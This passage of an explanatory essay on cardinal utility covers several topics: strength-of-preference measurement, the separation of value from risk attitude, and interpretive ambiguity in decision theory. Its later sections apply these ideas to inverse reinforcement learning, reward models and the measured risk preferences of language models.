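Suppes and Winet prove that anyone who satisfies all eleven has a value function whose differences match their comparisons of steps, and that this function is unique up to positive affine transformation. To place Middle, we set Worst at 0 and Best at 100 and find the outcome midway between them, which gets 50. The person ranks Middle below that outcome, so we find the outcome midway between it and Worst, which gets 25. The person ranks Middle above this one, so the next midpoint is between 25 and 50 and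 gets 37.5. After six midpoints, Middle lies between 39 and 41.

The original axioms treat a step up as equal to the same step down. Baccelli and Mongin find this absurd for preferences, because it would make a person indifferent between an improvement and its reversal. Suppes and others later replaced this requirement with a weaker condition on reversals. If moving from Worst to Middle is a smaller gain than moving from Middle to Best, then moving from Middle to Worst must be a smaller loss than moving from Best to Middle.

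The numbers still depend on one convention, representing steps by differences. We could instead label the three outcomes 1, 4 and 32 and compare steps by ratios. Middle is then 4 times Worst and Best is 8 times Middle, so the step up to Best is still the larger one. If we relabel every other outcome to match, all the comparisons of steps stay the same. Baccelli and Mongin therefore call such a scale "relatively cardinal", meaning that it is unique only once we have decided to represent steps by differences. They say the same of gamble-based utility, which is unique only once we have decided to use the expectation rule. But unlike the expectation rule, the difference convention doesn't specify how to choose between gambles, so Middle's 40 can have a meaning before anyone has adopted a decision rule.

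### Exchanges and trade-offs

Suppes and Winet had no objection to asking people to look inward, but they also wanted a way to compare steps by observing choices. They imagine a housewife who owns none of six household appliances of about the same price. An experimenter gives her a toaster and a waxer, then lets her swap either the toaster for a waffle iron or the waxer for a blender. If she swaps the toaster, she ends up with the waffle iron and the waxer instead of the toaster and the blender. So, provided that the values of the appliances add up,

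v(waffle iron) + v(waxer) > v(toaster) + v(blender),

which rearranges to

v(waffle iron) − v(toaster) > v(blender) − v(waxer).

This is the same algebra as for even gambles, except that she gets both appliances for certain instead of half a chance of each. Instead of an assumption about risk, the method needs the assumption that each appliance's value to her doesn't depend on whether she has the other. If she wants the blender mainly to mix batter for the waffle iron, having both is worth more to her than the sum of their separate values, and her swaps no longer measure steps. Suppes and Winet point out that this difficulty corresponds to the one a taste for gambling causes in the lottery method.

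They also suggest comparing steps by how much a person would pay for them. If someone would pay more to replace a toaster with a waffle iron than to replace a waxer with a blender, the first step is larger. The payments don't have to be proportional to the steps, as long as the person would always pay more for a larger step. Dyer and Sarin (1981), in *Relative Risk Aversion*, object that this brings in money as a second thing the person cares about. The method works only if the size of a step in one does not depend on how much the person has of the other, a condition they call difference independence.

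A related method uses trade-offs between attributes of a single option. Suppose a worker compares jobs only by pay and holiday.

1. The worker is indifferent between £30,000 with 30 days' holiday and £36,000 with 20 days.
2. The worker is also indifferent between £36,000 with 30 days' holiday and £44,000 with 20 days.
3. Each raise exactly makes up for the loss of the same ten days, so the step from £30,000 to £36,000 equals the step from £36,000 to £44,000.

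Repeating the procedure marks out equal steps all along the pay scale. Debreu's 1959 paper *Topological methods in cardinal utility theory* (Debreu, 2013) derives cardinal utility for independent factors like these from a theorem about three families of parallel lines. On a graph with pay on one axis and holiday on the other, the families are the lines of equal pay, the lines of equal holiday and the worker's indifference curves. If stretching the two axes can turn the indifference curves into parallel straight lines, the stretched axes are the value scales, and a job's value is the sum of its positions on them. With three or more attributes, such scales exist, roughly, if preferences are continuous and trade-offs within any group of attributes never depend on the rest.

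Fishburn (1968) remarks in *Utility Theory* that anyone who has weighed the pros and cons of several options has used a version of additive utility. But equal compensation does not guarantee equal strength of preference, so we also need Dyer and Sarin's difference independence to read the worker's pay scale as a measure of how much better one salary is than another.

How consistently a person chooses is not a reliable measure of the size of a step either. If someone takes tea over coffee nine times in ten, but coffee over milk only six times in ten, it doesn't follow that the step from coffee to tea is the larger one. Savage had a counterexample, which Baccelli and Mongin retell. A boy wavers between a pony and an ordinary bicycle, slightly favoring the pony. He also wavers between the pony and a better bicycle, slightly favoring the bicycle. Yet he never hesitates between the two bicycles.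 If consistency measured the steps, the step from the ordinary bicycle to the better one would be the sum of two very small steps, so he should waver there too. Presumably he doesn't because the bicycles are easier to compare with each other than with a pony.

### Separating value from attitude to risk

Once value has its own scale, we can ask what people's choices between gambles add to it. Dyer and Sarin begin with someone who is indifferent between three oranges for certain and an even chance of eight oranges or none. The gamble gives four oranges on average, so economists would usually call this person risk averse. But if the person values going from no oranges to three as much as going from three to eight, then three oranges is exactly halfway in value between none and eight. The gamble's average value therefore equals the value of three oranges. The person is indifferent because extra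 oranges matter less and less, and the risk makes no difference. Dyer and Sarin call such a person "relatively risk neutral".

They express gamble-based utility as a function of value, u(x) = f(v(x)), where x is an amount of something such as oranges or money. Differentiating once gives u′ = f′v′, and differentiating again gives u″ = f″(v′)² + f′v″. Dividing the second result by the first and changing the signs gives

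−u″/u′ = −v″/v′ + v′ × (−f″/f′).

The left-hand side is the standard measure of risk aversion, due to John Pratt and Kenneth Arrow. The equation splits it into the rate at which further units lose value, −v″/v′, and a term that depends on the curvature of f, −f″/f′, which is Dyer and Sarin's measure of relative risk attitude. This measure is zero if f is a straight line, positive if the person dislikes risk after allowing for diminishing value, and negative if the person likes it.

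The standard measure can mislead in either direction. Suppose the value of money to someone grows as its square root, but they rank gambles by average payout. By the standard measure, they are neutral about risk. But u = v², so f curves upward, and they like risk just enough to cancel out the diminishing value of extra money.

Suppose that, for a new chooser, Middle lies 60 per cent of the way up from Worst to Best in value. This person will give up Middle only for at least a 75 per cent chance of Best, with Worst otherwise. Gamble-based utility therefore puts Middle at 75, and f turns values of 0, 60 and 100 into 0, 75 and 100. Each point of value adds 75 ÷ 60 = 1.25 points of u between Worst and Middle, but only 25 ÷ 40 = 0.625 between Middle and Best. Because f flattens as value rises, the chooser is relatively risk averse.

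Three points do not determine the whole curve. Dyer and Sarin report an argument by David Bell and Howard Raiffa that a rational person's relative risk attitude should be constant, which would make f exponential. If Bell and Raiffa are right, a curvature of about 0.0136 per point of value fits this person, and we can use it to predict the person's other choices too.

| Value of the sure outcome | Chance of Best that is just as good |
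|---|---|
| 34 | 50% |
| 50 | 66% |
| 60 | 75% |
| 90 | 95% |

According to the table, the chooser would swap G for a certain outcome only 34 points up the value scale, although the midpoint is 50. They would therefore give up about 16 points of value to avoid the risk. If they demanded an 80 per cent chance of Best before giving up the outcome at 50, Bell and Raiffa's assumption would not hold for them.

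The separation has practical uses. When several experts each assess one aspect of a decision, Dyer and Sarin suggest asking them only for value functions and then applying the decision maker's own attitude to risk, which keeps the experts' risk attitudes out of the result. A car buyer may easily answer questions about gambles on price but struggle with gambles on appearance. An analyst could work out f from the answers about price and apply it to the buyer's value function for appearance. This second use assumes that a person's relative risk attitude is the same for every attribute, which Dyer and Sarin offer as a hypothesis to test.

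Some theorists think that f ought to be a straight line, which would make the two kinds of number the same apart from zero and unit. The economist John Harsanyi held that choices between lotteries should depend only on how strongly people prefer the outcomes. Ellsberg and Fishburn objected that the axioms for strength of preference do not involve risk, so they imply nothing about lotteries. Baccelli and Mongin, following Luce and Raiffa, make the converse point that von Neumann and Morgenstern's axioms do not refer to how much better one outcome is than another, so without further axioms the resulting utility differences can express only attitudes to risk. Bouyssou and Vansnick, in *'Utilite cardinale' dans le certain et choix dans le risque*, give necessary and sufficient conditions for the two functions to match. A person can satisfy the axioms for both lotteries and strength of preference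 without meeting those conditions.

### The value of a chance

The philosopher Richard Bradley treats attitudes to risk as part of value. He proposes that people care about chances as well as outcomes, and that a 75 per cent chance of a good thing need not be worth 75 per cent as much as the thing. He uses Richard Jeffrey's framework, in which anything that could be true has a value, including the claim that one has a certain chance of Best. *Expected Utility Theory, Jeffrey's Decision Theory, and the Paradoxes* (Mongin and Baccelli 2020) examines the version of this framework in Bradley's *Decision Theory with a Human Face* (2017).

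In Jeffrey's framework, the value of a claim is the average value of the different ways it could be true, weighted by their probabilities. A 75 per cent chance of Best can end in two ways, so its value is

0.75 × v(Best, having had a 75% chance of it) + 0.25 × v(Worst, having had a 75% chance of Best).

If past chances make no difference once the result is known, these two values are 100 and 0, and the chance is worth 75. The chooser who values Middle at 60 and swaps it for a 75 per cent chance of Best must value that chance at only 60. Missing out on Best may hurt more after coming so close, in which case Worst would be worth −60 here instead of 0. Alternatively, Best may be worth only 80 when it comes by luck. Bradley and his co-author Orri Stefánsson deny that rationality requires indifference to past chances, so they do not think it requires the value of a chance to be proportional to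 its size.

The proposal lets a cautious person explain their caution by what they care about, whereas Dyer and Sarin would only measure the curvature of f. However, its numbers are less well justified. Mongin and Baccelli object that the expected-utility formulas Bradley derives in Jeffrey's framework require values to be fixed up to a positive affine transformation, which the framework's basic theorem does not do. One remedy is to add a separate ranking of claims by how likely the person thinks they are, but then preferences are no longer the only starting point.

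### Why value still needs a rule

A value function gives the numbers 0, 40 and 100 a meaning that does not depend on any rule for gambles, but it does not determine whether to choose S or G. People who agree on these values, and so on how much better Best is than Middle, still take G if they average the values and S if they square the probabilities. A defender of this view can therefore accept the whole argument that utilities need a decision rule, as long as "need" means that people need the rule to choose.

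Under Bradley's proposal, v ranks G against S if it includes a value for every chance of Best. But v is then a function on lotteries, and the values of Worst, Middle and Best alone do not determine its other values.

An independent measure of value does make it easier to find out which rule a person follows. The chooser who values Middle at 60 and demands a 75 per cent chance of Best in exchange for it might be averaging f(v), with Middle counting as 75, or might be averaging the original values after raising probabilities to the power 1.78, so that 0.75 counts as 0.6. The kind of choice that identifies someone who squares probabilities can also distinguish these two rules. If the chooser averages f(v), an even chance of Middle or Best is worth the same to them as an 87.5 per cent chance of Best. If they transform probabilities, the matching chance is about 83 per cent.

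### Are people's comparisons of steps clear enough?

All this requires that people can compare steps, and many economists have doubted that they can. Roy Allen wrote in 1935 that no act of choice could express such a comparison, so only introspection could support it. Even someone who gives a confident answer may be thinking about risk. Asked whether the step from Worst to Middle is larger than the step from Middle to Best, a person might imagine holding Middle and wonder whether to stake it on a coin toss for Best. The answer would then express a preference between S and G, and v would be the same function as u.

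The appliance swaps address both worries because they are choices that involve no chance. But if both swaps are for the worse, the housewife would rather keep what she has, so the experimenter must force her to pick one. Baccelli and Mongin reply that experimenters routinely put people in artificial situations, and that a choice between swaps is no stranger than a choice between lotteries with numerical probabilities. The experimenter can also avoid forced swaps by offering the same exchanges in reverse, as improvements, and using the axiom about reversals to infer her preference between the original swaps.

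This shows that comparisons of steps can have a basis in choice, but not that people's answers are precise or consistent enough to satisfy the axioms. Luce and Suppes wrote in 1965 that they knew of no experiments that had tried to measure utility differences in these ways. Dyer and Sarin concede that no observed choice can verify the answers people give when they judge differences directly, and see the challenge as helping people to introspect better. However, *The Relationship Between Risk Attitude and Strength of Preference*, a field study of 253 farmers, found that the two kinds of number measure different things. If the answers were always really about gambles, the two should agree whenever researchers measure both.

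## The view that utilities, beliefs and rule can only be read together

Suppose that G depends on a coin, with Best on heads and Worst on tails, and that someone chooses S instead. They may value Middle at more than 50, they may be cautious, or they may think the coin favors tails. For someone who gives heads a 0.3 chance and goes by expected utility, G is worth 30. They would choose S if they valued Middle at 40, even without being cautious.

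Each explanation combines claims about values, beliefs and the rule. According to the third view, the numbers get their meaning from this combination. The right combination is the one that makes the best sense of the person's behavior and attitudes as a whole. "Middle is worth 40 to her" is then part of a larger claim about what she believes and how she chooses.

Many interpretations fit the same choices, which supports this view. Equivalent pairs show that utilities and the rule can change together without affecting any choice, even when the probabilities are given. An observer who also has to infer the probabilities has even more interpretations to choose from.

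### Beliefs on a scale from 1 to 10

Probabilities run from 0 to 1, and the probability that either of two incompatible events happens is the sum of their probabilities. Zynda (2000), in *Representation Theorems and Realism About Degrees of Belief*, pointed out that preferences that fit the expectation rule also fit beliefs that break these laws. The example replaces each probability p with b = 9p + 1, so impossible events get 1 and certain events get 10. For a fair coin, heads and tails get 5.5 each, which adds up to 11, but "heads or tails" gets 10.

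The rule has to change to match. For each event, we multiply the belief by the utility of the outcome and then subtract the utility once:

b × u − u = (9p + 1) × u − u = 9 × p × u.

The total for any option is therefore nine times its expected utility, so the ranking of options stays the same. G's total is 5.5 × 100 − 100 = 450, and S's total is 10 × 40 − 40 = 360.

Zynda concluded that only the features shared by every such representation are real. On this view, it can be a fact that someone thinks rain more likely than snow, but not that they think it *much* more likely. Meacham and Weisberg (2011), in *Representation Theorems and the Foundations of Decision Theory*, object that this discards too much. People decide instantly whether to stake a prize on 2 + 2 = 4 or on George W. Bush being an alien, but they need longer to choose between Bush being an alien and Dick Cheney being one. The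 obvious explanation is that the gap in confidence is enormous in the first case and tiny in the second. Zynda's position also rules out saying that one person is more confident of something than another, though we often need that comparison to explain why only one of them accepts it.

### Which redescriptions are only notation?

It would help to distinguish redescriptions that change the account of a person from those that only change the units. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* compares six descriptions that always yield the same preferences. The table applies them to S and G. Its first row describes the chooser with ordinary beliefs and utilities.

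| Belief in an event of probability p | Rule | Belief in heads | S | G |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| p | Average the utilities | 0.5 | 40 | 50 |
| 10p | Weight the utilities by the new numbers and add | 5 | 400 | 500 |
| 9p + 1 | Zynda's rule | 5.5 | 360 | 450 |
| 10 to the power p | Raise each belief to the power of the utility, then multiply | 3.16 | 10⁴⁰ | 10⁵⁰ |
| Square root of p | Rank-dependent rule that squares beliefs | 0.71 | 40 | 50 |
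| 0.8 for heads, 0.2 for tails | Average, after multiplying utilities by 0.625 on heads and 2.5 on tails | 0.8 | 40 | 50 |

Someone who thinks that beliefs and utilities are just summaries of preferences will treat all six rows as the same description. *Realism and Representations in Decision Theory* argues that if beliefs are instead real psychological states that help to cause preferences, the first four rows are one description in four notations, while the last two describe people with different minds.

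The argument relies on an analogy with length. When we lay two rods end to end, their lengths in metres add up. We could instead record each length as 10 to the power of its length in metres, and then the numbers for the two rods would multiply. The rods would be the same, but we would have to rewrite every law that mentions length. For example, the force needed to stretch a spring is proportional to the distance stretched. If we put the new numbers into the old formula, it would give a force for an unstretched spring, because a distance of zero is now recorded as 1. Zynda's scale also needs a rewritten decision rule, but that is no reason to think it describes different beliefs.

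A new description must meet two conditions to count as a change of notation rather than a change of psychology. It must have the same independent ingredients, so that any beliefs can still go with any utilities. It must also relabel each ingredient value by value, so that equal numbers stay equal. The fifth row fails the first condition because it adds an ingredient, an attitude to risk, which happens to cancel out the distortion in the beliefs. The last row fails the second because heads and tails both had a probability of 0.5 and now have 0.8 and 0.2.

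The last row is an example of *state-dependent utility*, in which the value of an outcome depends on the circumstances in which it occurs. This is common. Prize money, for instance, may mean less to someone who falls seriously ill. But it lets an observer explain the same choices with different combinations of beliefs and values. The person may think the coin is fair and care equally about what happens on heads and tails, or may be fairly confident of heads and care four times as much about what happens on tails. Savage's method of finding probabilities from preferences rules out the second reading by assuming that the value of an outcome never depends on the circumstances. Meacham and Weisberg point out that the standard theorems therefore misdescribe anyone for whom it does.

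### Trading probability against value

In Jeffrey's theory, which gives values to claims as well as to worlds, a change in beliefs can be offset by a change in values so that preferences stay the same. This holds even if each world has a single value and the expectation rule is fixed. For example, preferences based on two equally likely worlds with values 1 and −1 also fit a description in which the better world has probability 0.75 and value 0.667, and the worse one has probability 0.25 and value −2.

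The general transformation uses four constants:

new probability = old probability × (c × old value + d)

new value = (a × old value + b) ÷ (c × old value + d).

In the example, a = 1, b = 0, c = ½ and d = 1.

1. For the better world, c × 1 + d = 1.5. Its probability becomes 0.5 × 1.5 = 0.75 and its value becomes 1 ÷ 1.5 = 0.667.
2. For the worse world, c × (−1) + d = 0.5. Its probability becomes 0.5 × 0.5 = 0.25 and its value becomes −1 ÷ 0.5 = −2.
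3. The new average is 0.75 × 0.667 + 0.25 × (−2) = 0.5 − 0.5 = 0, the same as the old average, ½ × 1 + ½ × (−1) = 0.

The transformation works for any number of worlds. When we multiply a world's new probability by its new value, the factor c × value + d cancels, leaving the old probability times (a × value + b). Adding these up over the worlds in which a claim is true, and dividing by the claim's new probability, gives

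new value of the claim = (aV + b) ÷ (cV + d),

where V is the claim's old value. This rises as V rises, provided that ad − bc is positive, so the person ranks all claims as before. The factor must also be positive for every world, and it must average 1 so that the new probabilities add up to 1.

Under these conditions, the ambiguity disappears for a person whose values have no upper or lower limit. In that case c must be zero, because otherwise the factor would be negative for some sufficiently good or bad claim. When c is zero, the probabilities stay the same and the values change only in their zero and unit. But it is hard to see what would show that anyone's values are unbounded in both directions.

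The two descriptions differ in the beliefs they attribute to the person, not just in notation. In one, the person considers the two worlds equally likely, and in the other, they consider the better world three times as likely as the worse one. The Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Notes to Decision Theory* cite a theorem which implies that this is typical. In the infinite setting of Jeffrey's theory, any two different probability functions rank at least one pair of claims differently by likelihood.

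Some theorists see the looser link between values and worlds as an advantage. In *An Orthodox Case Against Utility Functions* (AI Alignment Forum, 2020), abramdemski favors Jeffrey's approach partly because people can always add another fact to a world they imagine. Values then attach directly to claims, and no utility function on complete worlds is required. Vanessa Kosoy replied that the approach still needs an account of what language the claims are in and how their values should change with new observations. Kosoy would keep the utility function and define it on the world as the agent already describes it, which need not be at the level of physics.

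### Does fitting a person's preferences reveal their mind?

A representation theorem, such as von Neumann and Morgenstern's or Savage's, shows that anyone whose preferences satisfy its axioms chooses *as if* maximizing the expected value of some utility function. Meacham and Weisberg deny that this function must describe the person's own utilities, since someone can choose as if they had utilities they don't have.

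They illustrate the gap with Sherlock Holmes. Suppose Holmes maximises expected utility until a blow to the head gives him the beliefs and desires of his enemy Moriarty but leaves his preferences between actions unchanged. Holmes now wants Irene Adler in danger and is confident that a certain plan would endanger her, but he still prefers the plan that keeps her safe. The theorem assigns him the same probabilities and utilities as before, although they no longer describe his beliefs and desires.

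Anyone who objects that nobody could be in such a state is assuming some connection between beliefs, desires and preferences that the theorem does not establish. Meacham and Weisberg argue that every way of adding that connection has a drawback.

If the connection is supposed to be a fact about people, the evidence is against it. Many people will drive across town to save $10 on $50 of groceries, but not to save $10 on a $2,295 computer. Several other theories, including rank-dependent ones, fit people's choices better than the theory that people approximately maximise expected utility, and they are no more detailed. A more cautious claim is that the theorem would reveal people's beliefs and utilities if their preferences were perfectly orderly. But nobody has evidence about such people, who might have orderly preferences for different reasons.

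Some instead think that the expectation rule defines utility. Everyone who has utilities would then maximise expected utility automatically, so advising them to do so would be pointless. Meacham and Weisberg also argue that this advice doesn't follow from the requirement to have orderly preferences. If drinking a fine whisky has the highest expected utility for Jones, he can still pour it down the sink without breaking any axiom, as long as his preferences match those of some possible puritan.

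The *Notes to Decision Theory* reply that the expected-utility description is still the best explanation of orderly preferences, and so probably identifies the beliefs and desires behind them. This inference is reasonable for someone whose preferences are orderly, and it makes Holmes's condition unlikely but not impossible. It is weaker for the people in the experiments, because other theories explain their choices better.

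Meacham and Weisberg argue against inferring people's beliefs and utilities from their preferences alone, which the third view does not require. They note that beliefs are also connected with perception, memory, anger and fear. Many people who know that cockroaches are harmless would leave the room rather than brush one off a desk. An interpreter who looked only at that choice would wrongly conclude that they think cockroaches are dangerous, but would avoid the mistake by also considering what they say and how they react.

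### Planners and rewards

Computer scientists face the same problem when they want a program to infer someone's goals from their behavior. They often describe behavior by a *policy*, which specifies an action for every situation, and goals by a *reward function*, which gives a number to each action in each situation. *Inverse reinforcement learning* is the attempt to infer the reward function from the policy.

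To infer a person's reward function from their actions, a program needs some assumption about how the person gets from rewards to actions. Armstrong and Mindermann (2017), in *Occam's razor is insufficient to infer the preferences of irrational agents*, call this link a *planner*, which includes the person's decision rule, biases and mistakes. They prove that any reward function is compatible with any policy, given a suitable planner.

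Three extreme cases make the point. Imagine a person who always takes S when offered S or G.

| Planner | Reward for S | Reward for G | Action |
|---|---|---|---|
| Maximises reward | 1 | 0 | S |
| Minimises reward | −1 | 0 | S |
| Takes S whatever the rewards are | 0 | 0 | S |

A program designed to help this person would hand over S under the first row and G under the second. Under the third, the person has no goal, so it makes no difference which one the program hands over. More observation can't settle which row is correct, because Armstrong and Mindermann assume the program already knows what the person would do in every situation. They also apply an earlier result about corrupted rewards, which shows that whatever a program does without knowing the reward function, there is some reward function on which it loses at least half of the maximum possible loss.

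Scientists usually choose between theories that fit the data equally well by preferring the simplest. Armstrong and Mindermann measure simplicity by the length of the shortest computer program that produces a description, and argue that this preference favors the wrong answers:

1. Anyone who has a planner and a reward function can get the policy by applying one to the other. So no pair that fits can be much simpler than the policy itself.
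2. Each of the extreme pairs takes only a few more lines than the policy. For example, "give reward 1 to whatever the policy does, and maximise" is enough to define the first.
3. The extreme pairs are therefore close to the simplest that fit.

A realistic pair has to contain much more. Irrelevant numbers, such as the last digits of a social security number, affect how much people will pay for things, and the effect seems to be stronger for chocolate than for wine. A realistic planner would have to include the strength of the effect in each case. Even if simplicity led to the realistic pair, it could not rule out a pair in which the person wants exactly the opposite and plans as if those wants were reversed, because reversing both parts adds almost nothing to the length of the description.

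The result depends on the programming language used to measure program length, and one could design a language in which the true pair has a one-character name. Armstrong and Mindermann prove that the extreme pairs are simple in languages that can express a few basic operations briefly. They also give arguments that realistic pairs are more complex, but this remains a conjecture.

### What each kind of data leaves open

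Most work on learning rewards avoids these extremes by assuming a particular planner. Some ambiguity remains even then, and its extent depends on the data. *Invariance in Policy Optimisation and Partial Identifiability in Reward Learning* (Skalse, Farrugia-Roberts and colleagues, 2023) works out what would remain undetermined with unlimited data and a correct assumption about the planner. It considers an agent who moves from situation to situation and collects a reward at each step, with later rewards counting for less. The discounted total of the rewards over a course of events is called its *return*.

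| Data | What remains undetermined |
|---|---|
| The best actions in each situation | Any change to the rewards that keeps the same actions best |
| Error-free comparisons between stretches of events | The unit, and in some environments everything except the order and the zero |
| Comparisons between stretches of events, with random errors of a known form | Nothing |
| Choices between lotteries over whole courses of events | The zero and unit of the returns, and how the reward is spread over the steps |

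In every row, the rewards for impossible or unreachable steps may also be left undetermined. The last row is von Neumann and Morgenstern's result in a new setting. Whole returns are determined as precisely as gamble-based utilities, but the rewards for single steps can vary further. We can assign each situation a "potential" and, at every step, add the discounted potential of the next situation to the reward and subtract the potential of the current one. Over a whole course of events, these changes cancel except for the potential of the starting point. If every starting point has the same potential, all returns shift by the same amount and the ranking of lotteries doesn't change.

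Oddly, comparisons with errors reveal more than comparisons without them. Under the usual assumption, people make more mistakes when two returns are closer together, so the frequency of mistakes measures the gap. Someone who never makes a mistake reveals only the order of the returns. Skalse and colleagues emphasise that this result relies heavily on the exact form of the errors and on unlimited data.

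A reward function that predicts behavior perfectly in one environment can fail badly in another. Suppose an action leads to Worst or Best with equal chances, and the agent's policy depends only on the action's average reward. We can then describe the agent as getting 0 for reaching Worst by this action and 100 for reaching Best, or 50 for each, or 100 for Worst and 0 for Best, because all three average 50. But if the chance of Best falls to 10 per cent, the averages become 10, 50 and 90, and the three descriptions can predict different behavior. Skalse and colleagues prove a general version of this result for rewards that can depend on where a step leads.

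### The scale of a learned reward

Developers use comparisons with errors to train language models, the systems behind chatbots. People compare pairs of responses, and the developers fit a *reward model* that gives each response a number. The standard assumption, known as the Bradley–Terry model, is that

chance of choosing A over B = 1 ÷ (1 + e^−(reward of A − reward of B)).

If the rewards are equal, the chance of choosing A is 50 per cent. It rises to 73 per cent if A's reward is higher by 1, 88 per cent if it is higher by 2, and 95 per cent if it is higher by 3. The amount of noise in people's choices therefore sets the unit of reward. If the same people became more distracted and chose A only 62 per cent of the time instead of 73, the fitted difference would fall from 1 to 0.5, even if they cared just as much about getting A.

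Suppose that people choose Middle over Worst 88 per cent of the time and Best over Middle 95 per cent of the time. The fitted rewards for Worst, Middle and Best could then be 0, 2 and 5, which places Middle 40 per cent of the way up. If a developer averages these rewards, G gets 2.5 and S gets 2, so G ranks higher. But none of the choices people made involved a gamble. Middle's position comes from how consistently people chose between certain outcomes, and Savage's story of the pony and the two bicycles shows that this consistency is a poor guide to how much better one outcome is than another. Averaging the rewards is a further assumption that the comparisons don't support.

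Whitfill and Slocum (2025), in *Beyond Ordinal Preferences*, prove that no training method that uses only judgments of the form "this response is better than that one" can always find the language model that the developer would prefer. For example, if one model corrects a dangerous medical error and another improves the style of two other answers, a count of wins favors the second model by two to one. In their proof, two developers agree about which response to each prompt is better but disagree about which prompts matter more. Their data are identical, so any method must give both the same model, and one of them would have preferred another.

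Whitfill and Slocum therefore took more than 25,000 pairs of responses and asked five people how much they would pay to replace the worse response with the better one. The answers took only about 6 to 10 per cent longer to collect than plain comparisons. In one experiment, two models differed on only three prompts, so people could also judge each model as a whole. Training on the amounts favored the model the person preferred in 90.27 per cent of 401 cases, compared with 83.29 per cent for training on plain comparisons. In the 48 cases where the two methods disagreed, the figures were 91.67 and 33.33 per cent.

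They also trained a small language model on the real data with each method. The two versions gave the preferred response about equally often, 51.6 per cent of the time with amounts and 51.1 per cent without. When the researchers weighted each case by what people would pay, the figures rose to 56.7 per cent with amounts and 52.8 per cent without. The version trained without amounts did better on style, by 66.7 to 55.6 per cent. This fits the idea that the amounts direct training towards what people consider important, rather than making the model more accurate overall.

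The experiment with three prompts is the most informative because it tests whether the separate dollar amounts add up to a person's overall judgement. They mostly do, although plain comparisons do almost as well. But the amounts are hypothetical, and the method assumes that each extra dollar is worth the same. It also assumes the independence axiom for preferences between models, which justifies adding results across prompts.

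Whitfill and Slocum note that their setting has the same mathematics as state-dependent utility, with prompts in place of states. Their formula has no separate term for how often a prompt comes up. A large reward difference could mean that the prompt is common or that it is important, and preferences between models do not show which.

### Language models as choosers

The noise and the values behind people's choices are both hidden, but a language model is easier to inspect. To produce each word or part of a word, it computes a score, called a *logit*, for every candidate, then picks one at random with chances that depend on the scores. A setting called *temperature* controls how random the pick is. If "A" and "B" are the only candidates and the logit for "A" is 1 higher, the model picks "A" 73 per cent of the time at a temperature of 1 and 88 per cent at 0.5.

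Buchanan and Foster (2026) point out in *The Innate Economic Preferences of Language Models* that this is the Bradley–Terry formula again, with logits as utilities and temperature as the scale of the noise. They asked twelve models to choose between investments, each described by an expected return and a standard deviation, and to answer with a single letter. They read the logits directly for models with public weights and estimated them from repeated answers for the rest.

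The estimates assume that the value of an investment is μ − βR, where μ is the expected return, R is the square of the expected return plus the square of the standard deviation, and β measures aversion to risk. One sample question offers a choice between a return of 5 per cent with a standard deviation of 10 per cent and a return of 12 per cent with a standard deviation of 20 per cent. In decimals, R is 0.0125 for the safer investment and 0.0544 for the riskier one. The safer investment has the higher value if β is above 0.07 ÷ 0.0419, or about 1.67.

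All twelve models were averse to risk, though how averse varied by developer. Buchanan and Foster also ran six tests of whether the choices came from stable preferences. The models almost always preferred an investment with a higher return and lower risk, ranked investments consistently across questions, and responded smoothly to gradual changes. They did worse when something irrelevant changed. Moving an option within the list could change its score, and adding a third investment worse than the other two could change how strongly a model preferred one of those two.

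Buchanan and Foster conclude that the order of a model's preferences is fairly stable but their intensity is not. Cardinal utilities need stable intensities. An observer could be confident that such a model ranks Middle between Worst and Best, but find that Middle's utility is 40 under one wording of the question and 60 under another. An observer who looks inside the model still has to interpret what they find. The logits are exact, but estimating β from them requires the formula for value and the assumption that a given difference in value produces the same difference in logits in every question. Under another formula, such as one that transforms probabilities, the same logits would imply a different attitude to risk.

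### Outside options

An observer can also get a chooser wrong by overlooking what else is available to them. Suppose someone averages the utilities 0, 40 and 100, but can exchange a bad result for a fallback worth 30. Worst is then effectively worth 30, while Middle and Best are unaffected. The person is indifferent between Middle and a gamble on Best when

100p + 30 × (1 − p) = 40,

which gives p = 1/7, or about 14 per cent. An observer who doesn't know about the fallback and applies the standard method will put Middle at 14 instead of 40. The person will look much bolder than they are.

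Uncertain fallbacks have a similar effect. If the person learns what the fallback is worth only after seeing the result of the gamble, an extra point of utility helps them only if the result is better than the fallback. This is more likely when the result is good, so extra points count for more near the top of the scale than near the bottom, which makes the person look fond of risk. Two people with the same utilities, beliefs and rule can therefore reveal different attitudes to risk because one has a better fallback.

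### Assumptions that narrow the readings

People constantly interpret each other's behavior despite this ambiguity, and their interpretations often agree. Armstrong and Mindermann infer that people must share assumptions that nobody could learn from behavior alone. They call these *normative assumptions* because they concern which goals are likely and what counts as roughly rational. For example, we normally assume that someone who fails to reach an achievable goal did not want to fail. This rules out the interpretation that people always choose the actions that least achieve their goals.

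Such assumptions vary between people. Armstrong and Mindermann cite evidence that Americans and Indians explain the same behavior in systematically different ways. People also disagree about which choices between gambles are rational, and some change their minds after hearing an argument. So two interpreters could disagree about someone's utilities because they have different standards of rationality, and they could not tell from the person's choices which of them was right.

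Researchers can instead rely on a psychological model of how people choose, but a slightly wrong model may lead to badly wrong conclusions. Skalse and Abate (2024), in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning*, studied three common models. The first assumes that people always choose the best action, and the other two assume, in different ways, that people choose better actions more often. The first model tolerates no error. The other two tolerate several kinds of error, but not a mistake about how much the person discounts the future or about how actions lead to results.

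Even a tiny mistake of either kind can produce a learned reward function that is at least about 0.5 away from the true one, on a scale where 1 is the greatest possible distance. This is a worst-case result, so the typical error may be smaller. Still, researchers often choose the discount rate arbitrarily, and psychological experiments suggest that people do not discount at a constant rate. *Partial Identifiability in Inverse Reinforcement Learning For Agents With Non-Exponential Discounting* (2024) examines the problem for agents whose discount rate varies.

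More varied evidence can replace some assumptions. Skalse and colleagues prove that if each of two data sources settles something the other leaves open, combining them leaves less undetermined than either does alone. They add that, within a single environment, most of the sources they studied leave the same things undetermined, so watching someone in several environments may help more than collecting another kind of data in the same one.

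To find out what the person who turned down G believes about the coin, an interpreter could offer them a choice between G and its mirror image, which gives Best on tails and Worst on heads. If the person is indifferent, they probably think the coin is fair, provided that how much Best and Worst matter to them doesn't depend on how it lands. The interpreter could then ask them to compare the step from Worst to Middle with the step from Middle to Best. If their answers put Middle at 40, turning down G is a sign of caution, provided that they weren't thinking about risk when they answered. These steps separate belief, value and rule, but they rely on both provisos, and the choice between S and G is not evidence for either.

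## Do numbers from gambles match judgements of value?

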